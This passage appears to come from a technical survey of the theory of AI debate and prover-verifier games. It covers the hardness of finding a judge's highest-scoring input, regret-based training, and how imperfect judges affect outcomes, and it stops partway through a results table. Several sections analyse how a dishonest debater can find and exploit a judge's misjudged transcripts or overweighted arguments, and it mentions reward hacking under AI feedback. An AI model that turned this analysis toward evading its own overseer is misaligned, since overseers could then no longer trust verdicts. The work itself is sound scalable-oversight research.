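A debater that can read the judge's weights still has to find a winning text. With one player, this means finding the input that the judge scores highest. With two players, each side's best text depends on the other's. The debaters are usually neural networks too, so training searches over their weights instead of over texts.

### One player: the highest-scoring input

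Deciding whether any text makes a judge accept is NP-complete, as noted earlier. Searching over continuous inputs, such as the vectors that Anil and colleagues let a prover send, is no easier in the worst case, even though one can follow the gradient of the score. The *reachability* problem is to decide whether some real-valued input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

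The hardness proof translates a logical formula into a network that checks clauses, like the shallow judges described earlier, but each variable can take any value between 0 and 1. An input of 1/2 is neither true nor false, but three such literals add up to more than 1 and pass the test. Katz and colleagues had added a small subnetwork to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets them through. Their replacement computes

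$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 - x\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac12 ,$$

which is 0 if $x$ is 0 or 1 and negative for every value in between. Requiring $z=0$ therefore forces each input to be a bit.

One hidden layer and one output are enough, as *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, a network with $2n+m$ hidden units can compute

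$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 - x_i\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i - \tfrac12\big)\Big] - \sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\textstyle\sum \text{literals in the clause}\big).$$

The first sum reaches its maximum of $n/2$ only if every input is a bit, and the second sum is 0 only if every clause is true. The highest possible score is therefore $n/2$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

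For the other half of the proof, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input and checking it. This method fails without a limit on how many digits the input needs. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are active. With the active units fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds a suitable input if one exists. If the number of ReLU units is bounded, an algorithm can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time by trying every pattern of active units.

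That case is no longer easy when the input is text. Suppose the input bits $x_i$ select some of the whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, let $s=\sum a_i x_i$, and let the judge's score be $-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)$. The highest possible score is 0 exactly when some of the numbers add up to $t$. Deciding whether they do is NP-complete if the numbers can have many digits, even though the judge has only two ReLU units. With 16-bit weights the problem is easy, because there are few enough possible sums to list them all.

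### Attention, precision and the length of the text

Attention alone does not make the search hard. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies a single attention head. Position $j$ has an attention score $s_j$ and a value $h_j$, and the head's output in a chosen direction is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The output can be at least $\lambda$ if and only if $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$ can be at least 0. If the reading token is fixed, each term in this sum depends only on the token at its own position, so one can maximize the sum by choosing the best token for each position separately, then search for the highest $\lambda$ at which the maximum is at least 0. For 200 positions and 50,000 tokens, this requires computing 10 million terms for each $\lambda$, although there are $10^{940}$ possible texts. If the reading token can vary too, one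 repeats the search for each candidate.

This works for a first layer, but in later layers what a position holds can depend on the whole text, so the choices can no longer be made separately. Continuous inputs are also harder here than text. If two tokens, one of them the reader, can each be any vector in a box, finding the worst case is NP-hard. When the attention score between them can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range unless P equals NP.

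Such upper bounds would be useful to a developer because a certified bound covers every input in a given set. A text found by search shows only that the maximum is at least as high as that text's score, and a better search might find a text that scores higher. Ataei's bounds for the heads of GPT-2 small are typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN, a standard method, but they cover only small changes to the tokens and one head at a time.

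For whole transformers, the complexity depends on how long the text can be and how precisely the network computes. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) study how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. EXPSPACE in the table is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it contains NEXP. An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm solves for every input.

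| Length of the text | Transformer | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $n$ tokens, time measured against $n$ | Any class that runs in polynomial time and includes a basic hard-attention model | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| At most $n$ tokens, time measured against the digits of $n$ | The same | NEXP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Fixed-width numbers, position codes that repeat | In NEXP | Sälzer and colleagues |
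| Unlimited | Fixed-width numbers, any position codes | Decidable and NEXP-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Fixed precision, each position attends to exactly one other | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |

The EXPSPACE result comes from small transformers that accept only extremely long texts. Suppose a text consists of blocks, each with a four-bit counter, a symbol and a separator. At each separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and checks that the counter has gone up by one. A text that runs from 0000 to 1111 must have 16 blocks, and with $n$-bit counters it must have $2^n$ blocks.

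The transformer can also attend to the most recent block with the same counter value, which lets it treat the text as a grid with $2^n$ columns and check each symbol against the one above it. The rows can represent successive values of a second counter with $2^n$ digits, so a complete text needs at least $2^{2^n}$ rows. With $n=10$, that is more than $10^{308}$ rows. The construction relies on attending to the most recent match. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem's complexity drops to NEXP if every layer instead attends to the earliest match among the preceding tokens.

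The rules of a debate set the message lengths, and the players have to write the messages out, so the NP-complete case applies. The harder cases matter for proving that a judge rejects every bad argument, whatever its length.

### Choosing a verifier that no prover can fool

In a prover–verifier game, the verifier must choose weights for which no message is misleading. This condition has the $\Sigma_2$P form "there are weights such that for all messages". The problem stays in $\Sigma_2$P if the verifier must be complete as well as sound on a list of questions with known answers, because an algorithm can guess the honest messages along with the weights.

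If the requirement covers all questions of a given length, there are too many honest messages to guess in advance. The condition becomes "there are weights such that for every question there is a message", which moves the problem up to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the true answers are easy to compute.

The version with a list is also $\Sigma_2$P-hard if the developer trains only part of the network. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether some $y$ satisfies $R(y,z)=1$ for all $z$. The frozen part of the network accepts the message $z$ exactly if $R(y,z)=0$, and the bits of $y$ are the trainable parameters. Some choice of $y$ then makes the verifier reject every message exactly if the answer to the original problem is yes.

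*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves a similar result for image-style classifiers. Finding a small change to an input that alters a ReLU network's classification is NP-hard, while training a network to resist such changes is $\Sigma_2$P-hard, even for a single example. The theorem is about worst-case inputs rather than typical data, and it covers changes within a given distance of an input rather than arbitrary messages. Training must also require something besides robustness, because a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. In prover–verifier games, the additional requirement is completeness.

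Marro and Lombardi also show that the asymmetry reverses if the defence runs when the input arrives. If a classifier searches for nearby changes before answering, its task is NP-hard, but fooling it is $\Sigma_2$P-hard. A judge could similarly look for a rebuttal before accepting an argument, as the opponent does in debate.

### Two players with best-response oracles

With two debaters, each one's best text keeps changing as the opponent learns. The multiplicative weights algorithm handles this, but it has to sample from a distribution over exponentially many texts. Fortnow and colleagues use an NP oracle to do the sampling. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies what players can achieve if an AI system supplies the responses.

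They measure learning by *regret*, the amount a player would have gained by using the best single text in every round. If the first debater submits $a_t$ in round $t$ and the opponent submits $b_t$, the first debater's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(a,b_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(a_t,b_t).$$

Low regret is enough to solve a zero-sum game approximately. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and both players have regret at most $\varepsilon T$ after $T$ rounds. If each player then picks one of its past texts uniformly at random, each is guaranteed an expected payoff within $2\varepsilon$ of the game's value.

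A *pure oracle* takes the opponent's past texts and returns the text with the highest total score against them. A player who submits that text every round can score very poorly. Suppose only two texts, A and B, matter. In the first round, A would score 0.5 and B would score 0. After that, B scores 1 and A scores 0 in even rounds, while A scores 1 and B scores 0 in odd rounds. From the second round on, the text with the higher total so far always scores 0. The player earns almost nothing, while always submitting A would earn about half the maximum.

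Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that, with $N$ possible texts, even a player that uses a pure oracle cleverly may need on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ steps of computation before its average regret becomes small. For 200-token texts, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{470}$. The result is better read as a bound on running time. Chen and colleagues cite it as a lower bound of $\sqrt{N}$ on regret itself, but regret cannot exceed the number of rounds.

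A *smooth oracle* adds a random number to each text's total before choosing the highest. This makes the player's choice unpredictable when several texts have similar totals. Kalai and Vempala's algorithm, *follow the perturbed leader*, calls such an oracle once per round and has expected regret of $O(\sqrt{T\ln N})$. The dependence on $\ln N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ makes the method feasible in principle for games played in text.

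If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing text $a$ has a simple form:

$$\Pr[a] \;=\; \frac{e^{\eta S(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta S(a')}}, \qquad S(a)=\sum_{s<t}J(a,b_s),$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly past scores affect the choice. This is the softmax function, and it is the same distribution that multiplicative weights uses. A standard analysis bounds the expected regret by $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. For 200-token texts, 433,000 rounds therefore bring the average regret down to 0.05, which is also the length of the near-optimal list that Lipton and Young's theorem gives for that error.

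#### Debates that are not zero-sum

Chen and colleagues also consider games in which the two players' rewards do not sum to a constant. In these games, they want each player to have low *internal regret* as well, meaning that the player could not have gained much by replacing every use of one particular text with another. If both players have low internal regret, their joint play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a mediator could draw a pair of texts and tell each player only its own, and neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

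Low internal regret alone means little when there are so many texts, because a player who picks uniformly among all of them uses each one so rarely that replacing it hardly changes the player's payoff. The paper's main algorithm therefore keeps both kinds of regret at $O(\sqrt{T\ln N})$. The computation it needs is polynomial in $T$ but very large. With the constants in the proof, reaching an average regret of 0.05 for 200-token texts takes about 31 million rounds, and each round needs about 680 million oracle calls for a 99% chance of success.

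Real debates may have a structure that makes good strategies easier to find. Only a small share of possible sentences bears on a given question, and Chen and colleagues analyse a similar game in which only $r$ texts earn substantial rewards. They show that play concentrates on those texts over time. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) develops this idea for games in which each player has an unknown subset of consistently better strategies. Its algorithms find these subsets and approach a correlated equilibrium of the smaller game within them.

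### Language models as smooth oracles

Sampling gives a language model roughly the right kind of randomness, but the model is a smooth oracle only if its probability of producing each text rises exponentially with the text's total score. Raising the sampling temperature does not achieve this, because it only flattens the model's existing probabilities without using the judge's verdicts.

A common form of reinforcement learning comes closer. It rewards the model for a high score and penalises it for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_0$. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, then the best possible policy for this objective is

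$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta S(a)} .$$

This is the softmax rule with extra initial weight on texts that are likely under the starting model. The extra weight also improves the regret bound by replacing the factor $\ln N$ with $\ln(1/\pi_0(a))$ in the comparison with a particular text $a$. If the starting model gives a good 200-token argument a probability of $e^{-200}$, the factor falls from 2,164 to 200, and 40,000 rounds are enough instead of 433,000. The guarantee is weaker for arguments that the starting model would almost never write.

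These theorems count each oracle call as a single step. But when $\eta S(a)$ is large enough, the softmax rule almost always returns the highest-scoring text, so a perfect smooth oracle would also have to solve the NP-complete search problem. The regret bounds do not cover the error of an approximate oracle.

#### An experiment with noisy debaters

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether randomness helps in practice, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both debaters and the judge. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read and quote the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments.

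A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge either voted or asked for more, and gave a probability for each answer. The control condition used no randomness, with every model always choosing its most likely next token. The experiment compared it with three alternatives:

- In *reward noise*, each debater saw the judge's probabilities with a random error added, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2.
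- In *debater sampling*, the debaters sampled their arguments at a temperature of 0.8.
- The *combined* condition used both.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three conditions than in the control. The improvement was largest in the combined condition, where it was statistically significant ($p=0.045$, one-tailed). The share of debates without a verdict also fell significantly in that condition ($p=0.035$). In the control condition, the judge's probabilities often stayed close to 50%. The judge nearly always let the debate run to the fifth round, when it was prompted to decide.

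This is weak evidence for the theory. The experiment compared three conditions to one control, so the usual correction for multiple tests would require a $p$-value below about 0.017. The debaters' weights never changed, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to learning over many rounds. The experiment also added one random number to the judge's estimate of who was ahead, whereas a smooth oracle gives every possible text its own random bonus.

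### Preference networks as payoffs

*Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) is a simultaneous exchange judged by a preference network, which reads a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. Each of two policies writes one of the responses and tries to have it preferred. At equilibrium, each policy's responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy.

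The usual alternative gives each response a single score and trains a policy to maximise it. Such scores cannot represent circular preferences, such as when people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time.

| Response | Average share of wins against the other two | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1/7 |
| B | 35% | 2/7 |
| C | 55% | 4/7 |

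A system that ranked responses by average wins would always give A, so an opponent could win 70% of the time by always giving C. The equilibrium policy uses A least often, because A does so well against B that the opponent has little reason to use B.

Both players have the same options, so the value is always 1/2 and only the policy needs computing. Computing it is no easier than finding optimal strategies for a simultaneous debate in general, because any such debate can be turned into a preference network. Each response contains one text for each side, and the network averages the verdicts of two debates, with the responses swapping sides between them. An equilibrium policy for this network then gives optimal strategies for both sides of the original debate.

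The convergence theorems assume that the learner can adjust the probability of every response directly. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges for policies stored as a table, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A later algorithm by Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) converges at a linear rate, meaning each step reduces the remaining error by at least a constant factor. The penalty is important for both results because, without it, simple learning rules can cycle, with each policy repeatedly shifting towards a response that beats the other's most probable one.

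Both algorithms have *last-iterate* guarantees, which apply to the policy at the end of training, whereas regret bounds apply to the average over all rounds. To use that average with language models, a developer would have to save a copy of the model from every round and choose one at random for each question.

Two-player zero-sum games are unusual in having such guarantees. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that unless P equals PPAD, no learning rule with efficiently computable steps converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if it can take exponentially many steps. If this is true, a debate game that rewards debaters for anything beyond winning could lose convergence as well as its value.

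### Strategies stored as network weights

The minimax theorem and the regret bounds rely on the fact that a player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it assigns to texts. Averaging two strategies therefore averages their payoffs. Averaging two networks' weights does nothing of the kind. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1\cdot x)\;+\;(-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-1\cdot x) \;=\; x .$$

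Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the output. Averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, and a network with those weights returns 0 for every input.

Without this linearity, the order of moves can matter even when both players know everything. Suppose that each debater has a single weight between −1 and 1, called $x$ and $y$, and that the first debater's payoff is $(x-y)^2$. If the second debater chooses last, it can copy $x$ and hold the payoff to 0. If it chooses first, its best choice is $y=0$, and the first debater gets 1. If the debaters can choose at random between several networks, the game has the same value whoever chooses first, but gradient descent on one pair of networks does not produce such a mixture.

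One way around the problem is to restrict strategies to mixtures of a few fixed models. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that compete for attention on social media. Each model's strategy is a list of weights over models trained on the opinions of different groups of people. The payoffs are concave in these weights, and when every group gets a positive weight, the equilibrium solves a system of linear equations. The same approach would work for debate. With 50 saved versions of each debater, a developer could estimate the average payoff for each of the 2,500 pairings and find an optimal mixture by linear programming. That mixture would be optimal only among mixtures of the saved versions, and a newly trained opponent might beat it.

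#### The hardness of min-max optimization

When two networks are trained against each other, the goal is usually a *first-order stationary point* rather than a global optimum. This is a pair of settings at which neither player can improve by following its gradient within the allowed range. Gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point efficiently when there is only one player. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one with two opposed players is PPAD-complete, even if the objective is a quadratic polynomial and the required precision shrinks only polynomially with the number of variables. A separate group obtained the quadratic result at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni had shown that the problem is PPAD-hard for more general objectives.

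The paper's main result concerns games between two teams. Members of a team receive the same payoff, but each chooses its probabilities independently. A team's payoff is linear in each member's strategy but not in all of them together, so a team resembles a network whose parts adjust separately.

| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | Polynomial time | Exact |
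| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small error |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Polynomially small error |

CLS is a subclass of PPAD whose problems can be solved by following a continuous function downhill, though this may take exponentially many steps. The two-against-one case is therefore more like ordinary optimization, and adding a second opponent removes that structure.

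A Nash equilibrium between teams is a weak goal, because it only rules out gains by one member at a time. In the earlier game with two forgetful copies, the copies win if they say the same bit and the opponent guesses the other bit. If all three toss separate coins, the copies win a quarter of the time and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. But if both copies switched to saying 0, they would win half the time against the same opponent. Finding even this kind of equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side.

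The proof starts from two problems known to be PPAD-hard. One is a circuit puzzle, and the other is a *linear variational inequality*, which is like the search for a stationary point but with a given linear function in place of the gradient. The proof combines them into a collection of small games, so that any approximate equilibrium gives a solution to at least one of the two problems. These games initially contain products of three variables. Anagnostides and colleagues rewrite the products in terms of cubes and approximate each cube by tangent lines. An extra variable selects the right tangent, so the objective contains products of only two variables. Finally, they group all the variables into two players on each side.

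These are worst-case results with the objective as part of the input, so they do not show that training fails for a particular judge. It is an open question whether team games remain hard when the allowed error is a fixed constant. This matters for debate, where an error of a few percentage points would often be acceptable.

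## When the judge is wrong on some transcripts

The theorems about what debate can decide assume that the judge applies the right rule to every transcript. A trained judge is right about most transcripts from some distribution, such as the debates in its training data. This is a much weaker property, because debaters who want to win choose among all the transcripts they can reach, not just those that are likely under that distribution. Optimal play may therefore lead to a transcript that wins only because the judge is wrong about it, in which case the winning answer depends on the judge's error and need not be true.

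The results on the complexity of play still hold when the judge is wrong on some transcripts, since they concern the scores it gives, correct or not. However, we can no longer infer what is true from who wins.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that bound the false-acceptance rate for every prover strategy from guarantees that bound only the average error over a distribution of tasks. Soundness requires a bound for every strategy, so high average accuracy on a test set does not establish it. A judge that errs on one in a million of the roughly $10^{940}$ possible 200-token texts still errs on about $10^{934}$ of them.

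### A debate with 1,000 transcripts

Suppose the honest debater follows a fixed strategy that would win under the correct rule, while the dishonest debater has 10 possible replies at each of 3 turns. The dishonest debater can then reach $10^3 = 1{,}000$ transcripts. If the judge misjudges each of them independently with probability 0.1%, the chance that it misjudges at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

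In a three-turn debate, a dishonest debater that replies at random wins one debate in 1,000, but one that plays optimally wins on 63% of questions. With a fourth turn, the optimal debater wins on more than 99.99% of questions. Keeping its success rate below 1% with three turns would require a judge error rate of about one in 100,000.

The 63% figure depends on the errors being independent. In every case in the next table, the judge misjudges 0.1% of transcripts on average, but the errors cluster differently.

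| How errors cluster | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| The judge is right about all 1,000 transcripts or wrong about all of them | 0.1% |
| Transcripts with the same first reply get the same verdict | 1.0% |
| Transcripts with the same first two replies get the same verdict | 9.5% |
| Errors are independent | 63% |
| Every question has exactly one misjudged transcript | 100% |

The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a dishonest debater can win. Clustering of errors within a question helps the honest debater, but the dishonest debater benefits when the same kind of error recurs across questions, because it only has to find that kind of error once, during training. If the errors are independent, it has to search for a new one on every question, which takes hundreds of queries each time if it cannot read the judge's weights.

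The assumption that the honest debater plays a fixed strategy matters even more. Suppose instead that it replies to each of the dishonest debater's moves, always has two replies that would win under the correct rule, and knows which transcripts the judge gets wrong. It can then choose replies that avoid those transcripts. If the judge's errors are independent, the dishonest debater's chance of being able to force a win drops from 63% to about $10^{-17}$. But the honest debater may not have a second good reply. In the halving debate about a machine's computation, the dishonest debater can confine its error to one half, which leaves the honest debater only one correct choice. The honest debater also has to learn the judge's errors to avoid them, just as the dishonest debater does to exploit them.

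### Gaps and repeated verdicts

A debate with a gap between its values for true and false claims can still separate them if the judge's error is small on every transcript. If the judge's score is always within $\eta$ of the correct score, then the expected score of every pair of strategies changes by at most $\eta$, and so does the value of the debate. For example, if the correct value is at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones, an error below 1/6 on every transcript keeps the value above 1/2 for true claims and below 1/2 for false ones. An average error below 1/6 doesn't guarantee this, because a judge that returns 0 or 1 is off by 1 wherever it is wrong, and a single such transcript can change the value from 0 to 1.

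Randomness outside the debaters' control can relax this requirement. In the probabilistically checkable debates described earlier, the referee can choose its test at random after the debaters have finished, so the judge can be wrong about some tests in every debate, as long as it isn't wrong about many in any one debate. Suppose that for every finished debate, the judge gets at most 10% of the possible tests wrong. Then an honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 90% of the time, and a good opponent still keeps a proposer with a false claim from winning more than about 43% of the time.

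Asking the judge several times removes only errors that vary from one call to the next. If each verdict is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others, the majority of 25 verdicts is wrong with probability $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The chance of any error among the 1,000 transcripts is then about 0.016%. But if a particular text misleads the judge on 90% of calls, the majority of 25 verdicts is almost certainly wrong.

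Combining different judges may not help much either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, then tried all ten possible panels of three from the best five. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Three judges of that accuracy would reach about 97% if their errors were independent. The paper concludes that the top judges' errors are highly correlated.

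### When telling the truth is the best strategy

A judge can also be wrong because it sees too little. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Kovařík and Carey, gives a way to measure the resulting error. A debate takes place in one of many possible worlds, and a function measures how far each answer is from the truth in that world. The debate is *ε-truth promoting* if the winning answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in every world when both debaters play optimally. A weaker definition averages the error over worlds.

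They apply this definition to *feature debate*, which generalises the pixel game. A world $w$ is a list of features, and the question asks for the value of a function $f(w)$ between 0 and 1. The debaters know the world. They state their answers, then reveal $N$ features each. They cannot lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge then computes the expected value of $f$ given the $2N$ revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins by the difference in distance. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.

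Let $h$ be the judge's final belief if the debater arguing for a high value speaks last, and $l$ the belief if that debater speaks first. Speaking second is an advantage, as noted earlier, so $l \le h$. With a random first speaker, the optimal answers are exactly those between $l$ and $h$. The worst-case error is therefore

$$\max\big(|l - f(w)|,\; |h - f(w)|\big).$$

If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, the error is 0, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With $N+1$ relevant features, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose each debater can reveal five features, and the answer is 1 only if six features all equal 1. The judge assigns each feature a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 1, but all six equal 1. An honest debater can reveal five of them, and its opponent will not reveal the sixth, so the judge assigns the true answer a probability of only 0.1%.

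Parity questions are hard in every world. If the question is whether an odd number of six fair bits are 1, the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until it has seen all six. Either debater can keep the judge from seeing them all by revealing none, so the only optimal answer is 1/2, which is always off by 1/2. On some questions, a dishonest debater can also stall. It raises an unlikely problem, its opponent has to use a turn on an equally unlikely fix, and with enough such problems the honest debater runs out of turns.

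Switching the order of speaking partially tests for such failures without requiring the true answer. If the judge's final belief is 0.8 when one side speaks last and 0.5 when the other does, the worst-case error is at least 0.15. However, a debate can pass this test and still have a large error. In the example with six features that must all equal 1, the order makes no difference, and the error is 0.999.

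#### Questions with smaller errors

Kovařík and Carey prove better bounds for two kinds of question. The first is a yes-or-no question on which each feature is independent evidence. Each revealed feature then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) by a fixed amount. Both debaters do best by revealing their strongest evidence, and the error is the difference between the evidence each side had no time to reveal. Suppose there are 20 features, each debater reveals its five strongest, and the weakest of these on each side shifts the log-odds by no more than 0.1. The ten remaining features can then shift the log-odds by at most 1 in total, so if the judge's final belief is 90%, the correct probability lies between 77% and 96%.

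The other kind is a question where some features matter much less than others. Each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, and the $i$-th feature can change the answer by at most $L/2^i$. After $n(n+1)/2$ rounds, either debater alone can keep the error to at most $L(n+2)/2^{n+1}$. For $L=1$, this bound is 11% after 15 rounds and 0.6% after 55. The paper simplifies the bound to $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$ after $N$ rounds, but its proof doesn't support the simpler bound for some short debates.

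All these bounds assume that the judge starts the debate with accurate beliefs about the world. The paper suggests modelling a biased judge as one that starts from the wrong probabilities, but leaves the analysis to future work. With independent evidence, an error in the judge's initial log-odds carries over to its final log-odds.

Errors in how the judge weighs arguments can do more damage, because debaters select the arguments it overweights. Suppose that no argument has any real weight, but the judge assigns each one a random weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds. One debater presents the best five of 1,000 arguments, which total about 1.43 log-odds on average. The other presents the best five of ten, which total about 0.37. A judge that started at 50% ends up about 74% confident in the side with more arguments to choose from, even though its errors average zero before the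 debaters select.

### Learning an unknown judge's rule

Kovařík and Carey's debaters know how the judge will react, and the debaters of Chen and colleagues can call an oracle that returns good responses. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that know only a class of possible verifiers and have to learn what the actual verifier accepts. For each verifier in the class, every yes-or-no question has a correct answer, which is the one a debater can defend against any reply. In each round, the debaters receive a question, the proposer states an answer, the proposer and responder exchange arguments, and the verifier gives its verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposed answer is wrong, even if the verifier accepts it.

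Rewarding the responder for winning rounds does not guarantee learning. In the worst case, the proposer always has an irrefutable argument, and the responder loses every round whatever it does. Judged by this worst case, all responder strategies are equally good, including one that helps the proposer defend false answers. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which a proposer and responder of this kind are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, although the proposer is expected to lose at most 1.5 rounds in total.

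They propose counting only the rounds that the responder could have won. The total number of mistakes is then at most the number of rounds the proposer loses plus the number the responder loses but could have won. In the same example, this objective reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5.

#### Competing and cooperating debaters

Even with the better objective, opposed debaters can fail where cooperative ones succeed. In another example from the paper, the verifier always reveals the answer to one special question, whatever the debaters write. The correct answer to every other question is no, but the proposer can defend it reliably only by guessing an unpredictable bit.

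Cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, since they know the answers to the other questions and need only one verdict on the special one. An opposed proposer tries to win, but on new ordinary questions it cannot avoid losing half the rounds in expectation. Guessing at random on the special question forever doesn't make this worst case worse, so it counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, the proposer is wrong half the time.

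The paper's introduction says that adversarial debaters cannot learn in such cases, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. A proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case guarantee and makes at most one mistake. The example shows that worst-case optimal play does not ensure learning, but it doesn't show that competition prevents learning. The cooperative debaters also want to find the correct answer from the start, whereas oversight uses an opponent because developers can't assume that a debater wants this.

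#### The cost of wrong verdicts

Lechner and colleagues also let the verifier give a wrong verdict in up to $k$ rounds. Let $d$ be the smallest number of mistakes that deterministic cooperative debaters can guarantee when all verdicts are correct. For every $d$, there is a class of verifiers for which $k$ wrong verdicts force $\Omega(kd)$ mistakes.

The proof uses a single question and $4d$ possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the verifier rejects everything, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument convinces it. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need $2d$ rounds to try them all. If they alternate between proposing yes and no during those rounds, they make $d$ mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first $k$ times, the debaters have to try every argument $k+1$ times before they can conclude that the answer is no. With $d=10$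 and $k=5$, the alternating strategy makes up to 60 mistakes instead of 10, and no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 30 mistakes in expectation.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each prediction, $k$ wrong labels are far less harmful. The learner makes at most $k + O(\sqrt{kL} + L)$ mistakes, where $L$ is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class, a measure of its complexity. If 1% of labels are wrong, the learner's error rate therefore approaches 1%. But in the debate example with $d = 50$, wrong verdicts in 1% of rounds can make the debaters wrong in about a quarter of all rounds.

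Lechner and colleagues keep the expected number of mistakes to at most $16kd$ by running $4k$ copies of an optimal learner. The copies decide each answer by majority vote. One randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments and learns from the verdict, so at most $k$ copies can receive a wrong verdict. The lower bound relies on a specially constructed class of verifiers and on wrong verdicts in the worst possible places, so it doesn't predict how a typical trained judge would affect learning.

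### What happens when players train against a model judge

Experiments can show whether trained players find a judge's errors, and the early results were mixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on two-choice questions from QuALITY, assigning each debater the wrong answer half of the time. The judge, which could not see the story, was more accurate when the debaters were better trained. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the comparison condition, *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. Training that model to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

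Training in the prover–verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues made solutions easier for people to check in limited time, but the prover reached only 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the prover into two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other learns to translate the solutions into a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that the equilibria of this game are exactly the translators that are both faithful and checkable, and reports stable training without the loss of accuracy.

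#### Debate against a frozen judge

The most direct test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, it also read a critique by a second player, which had the same weights as the solver and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The reward was the average of eight verdicts. The experimenters knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

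| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
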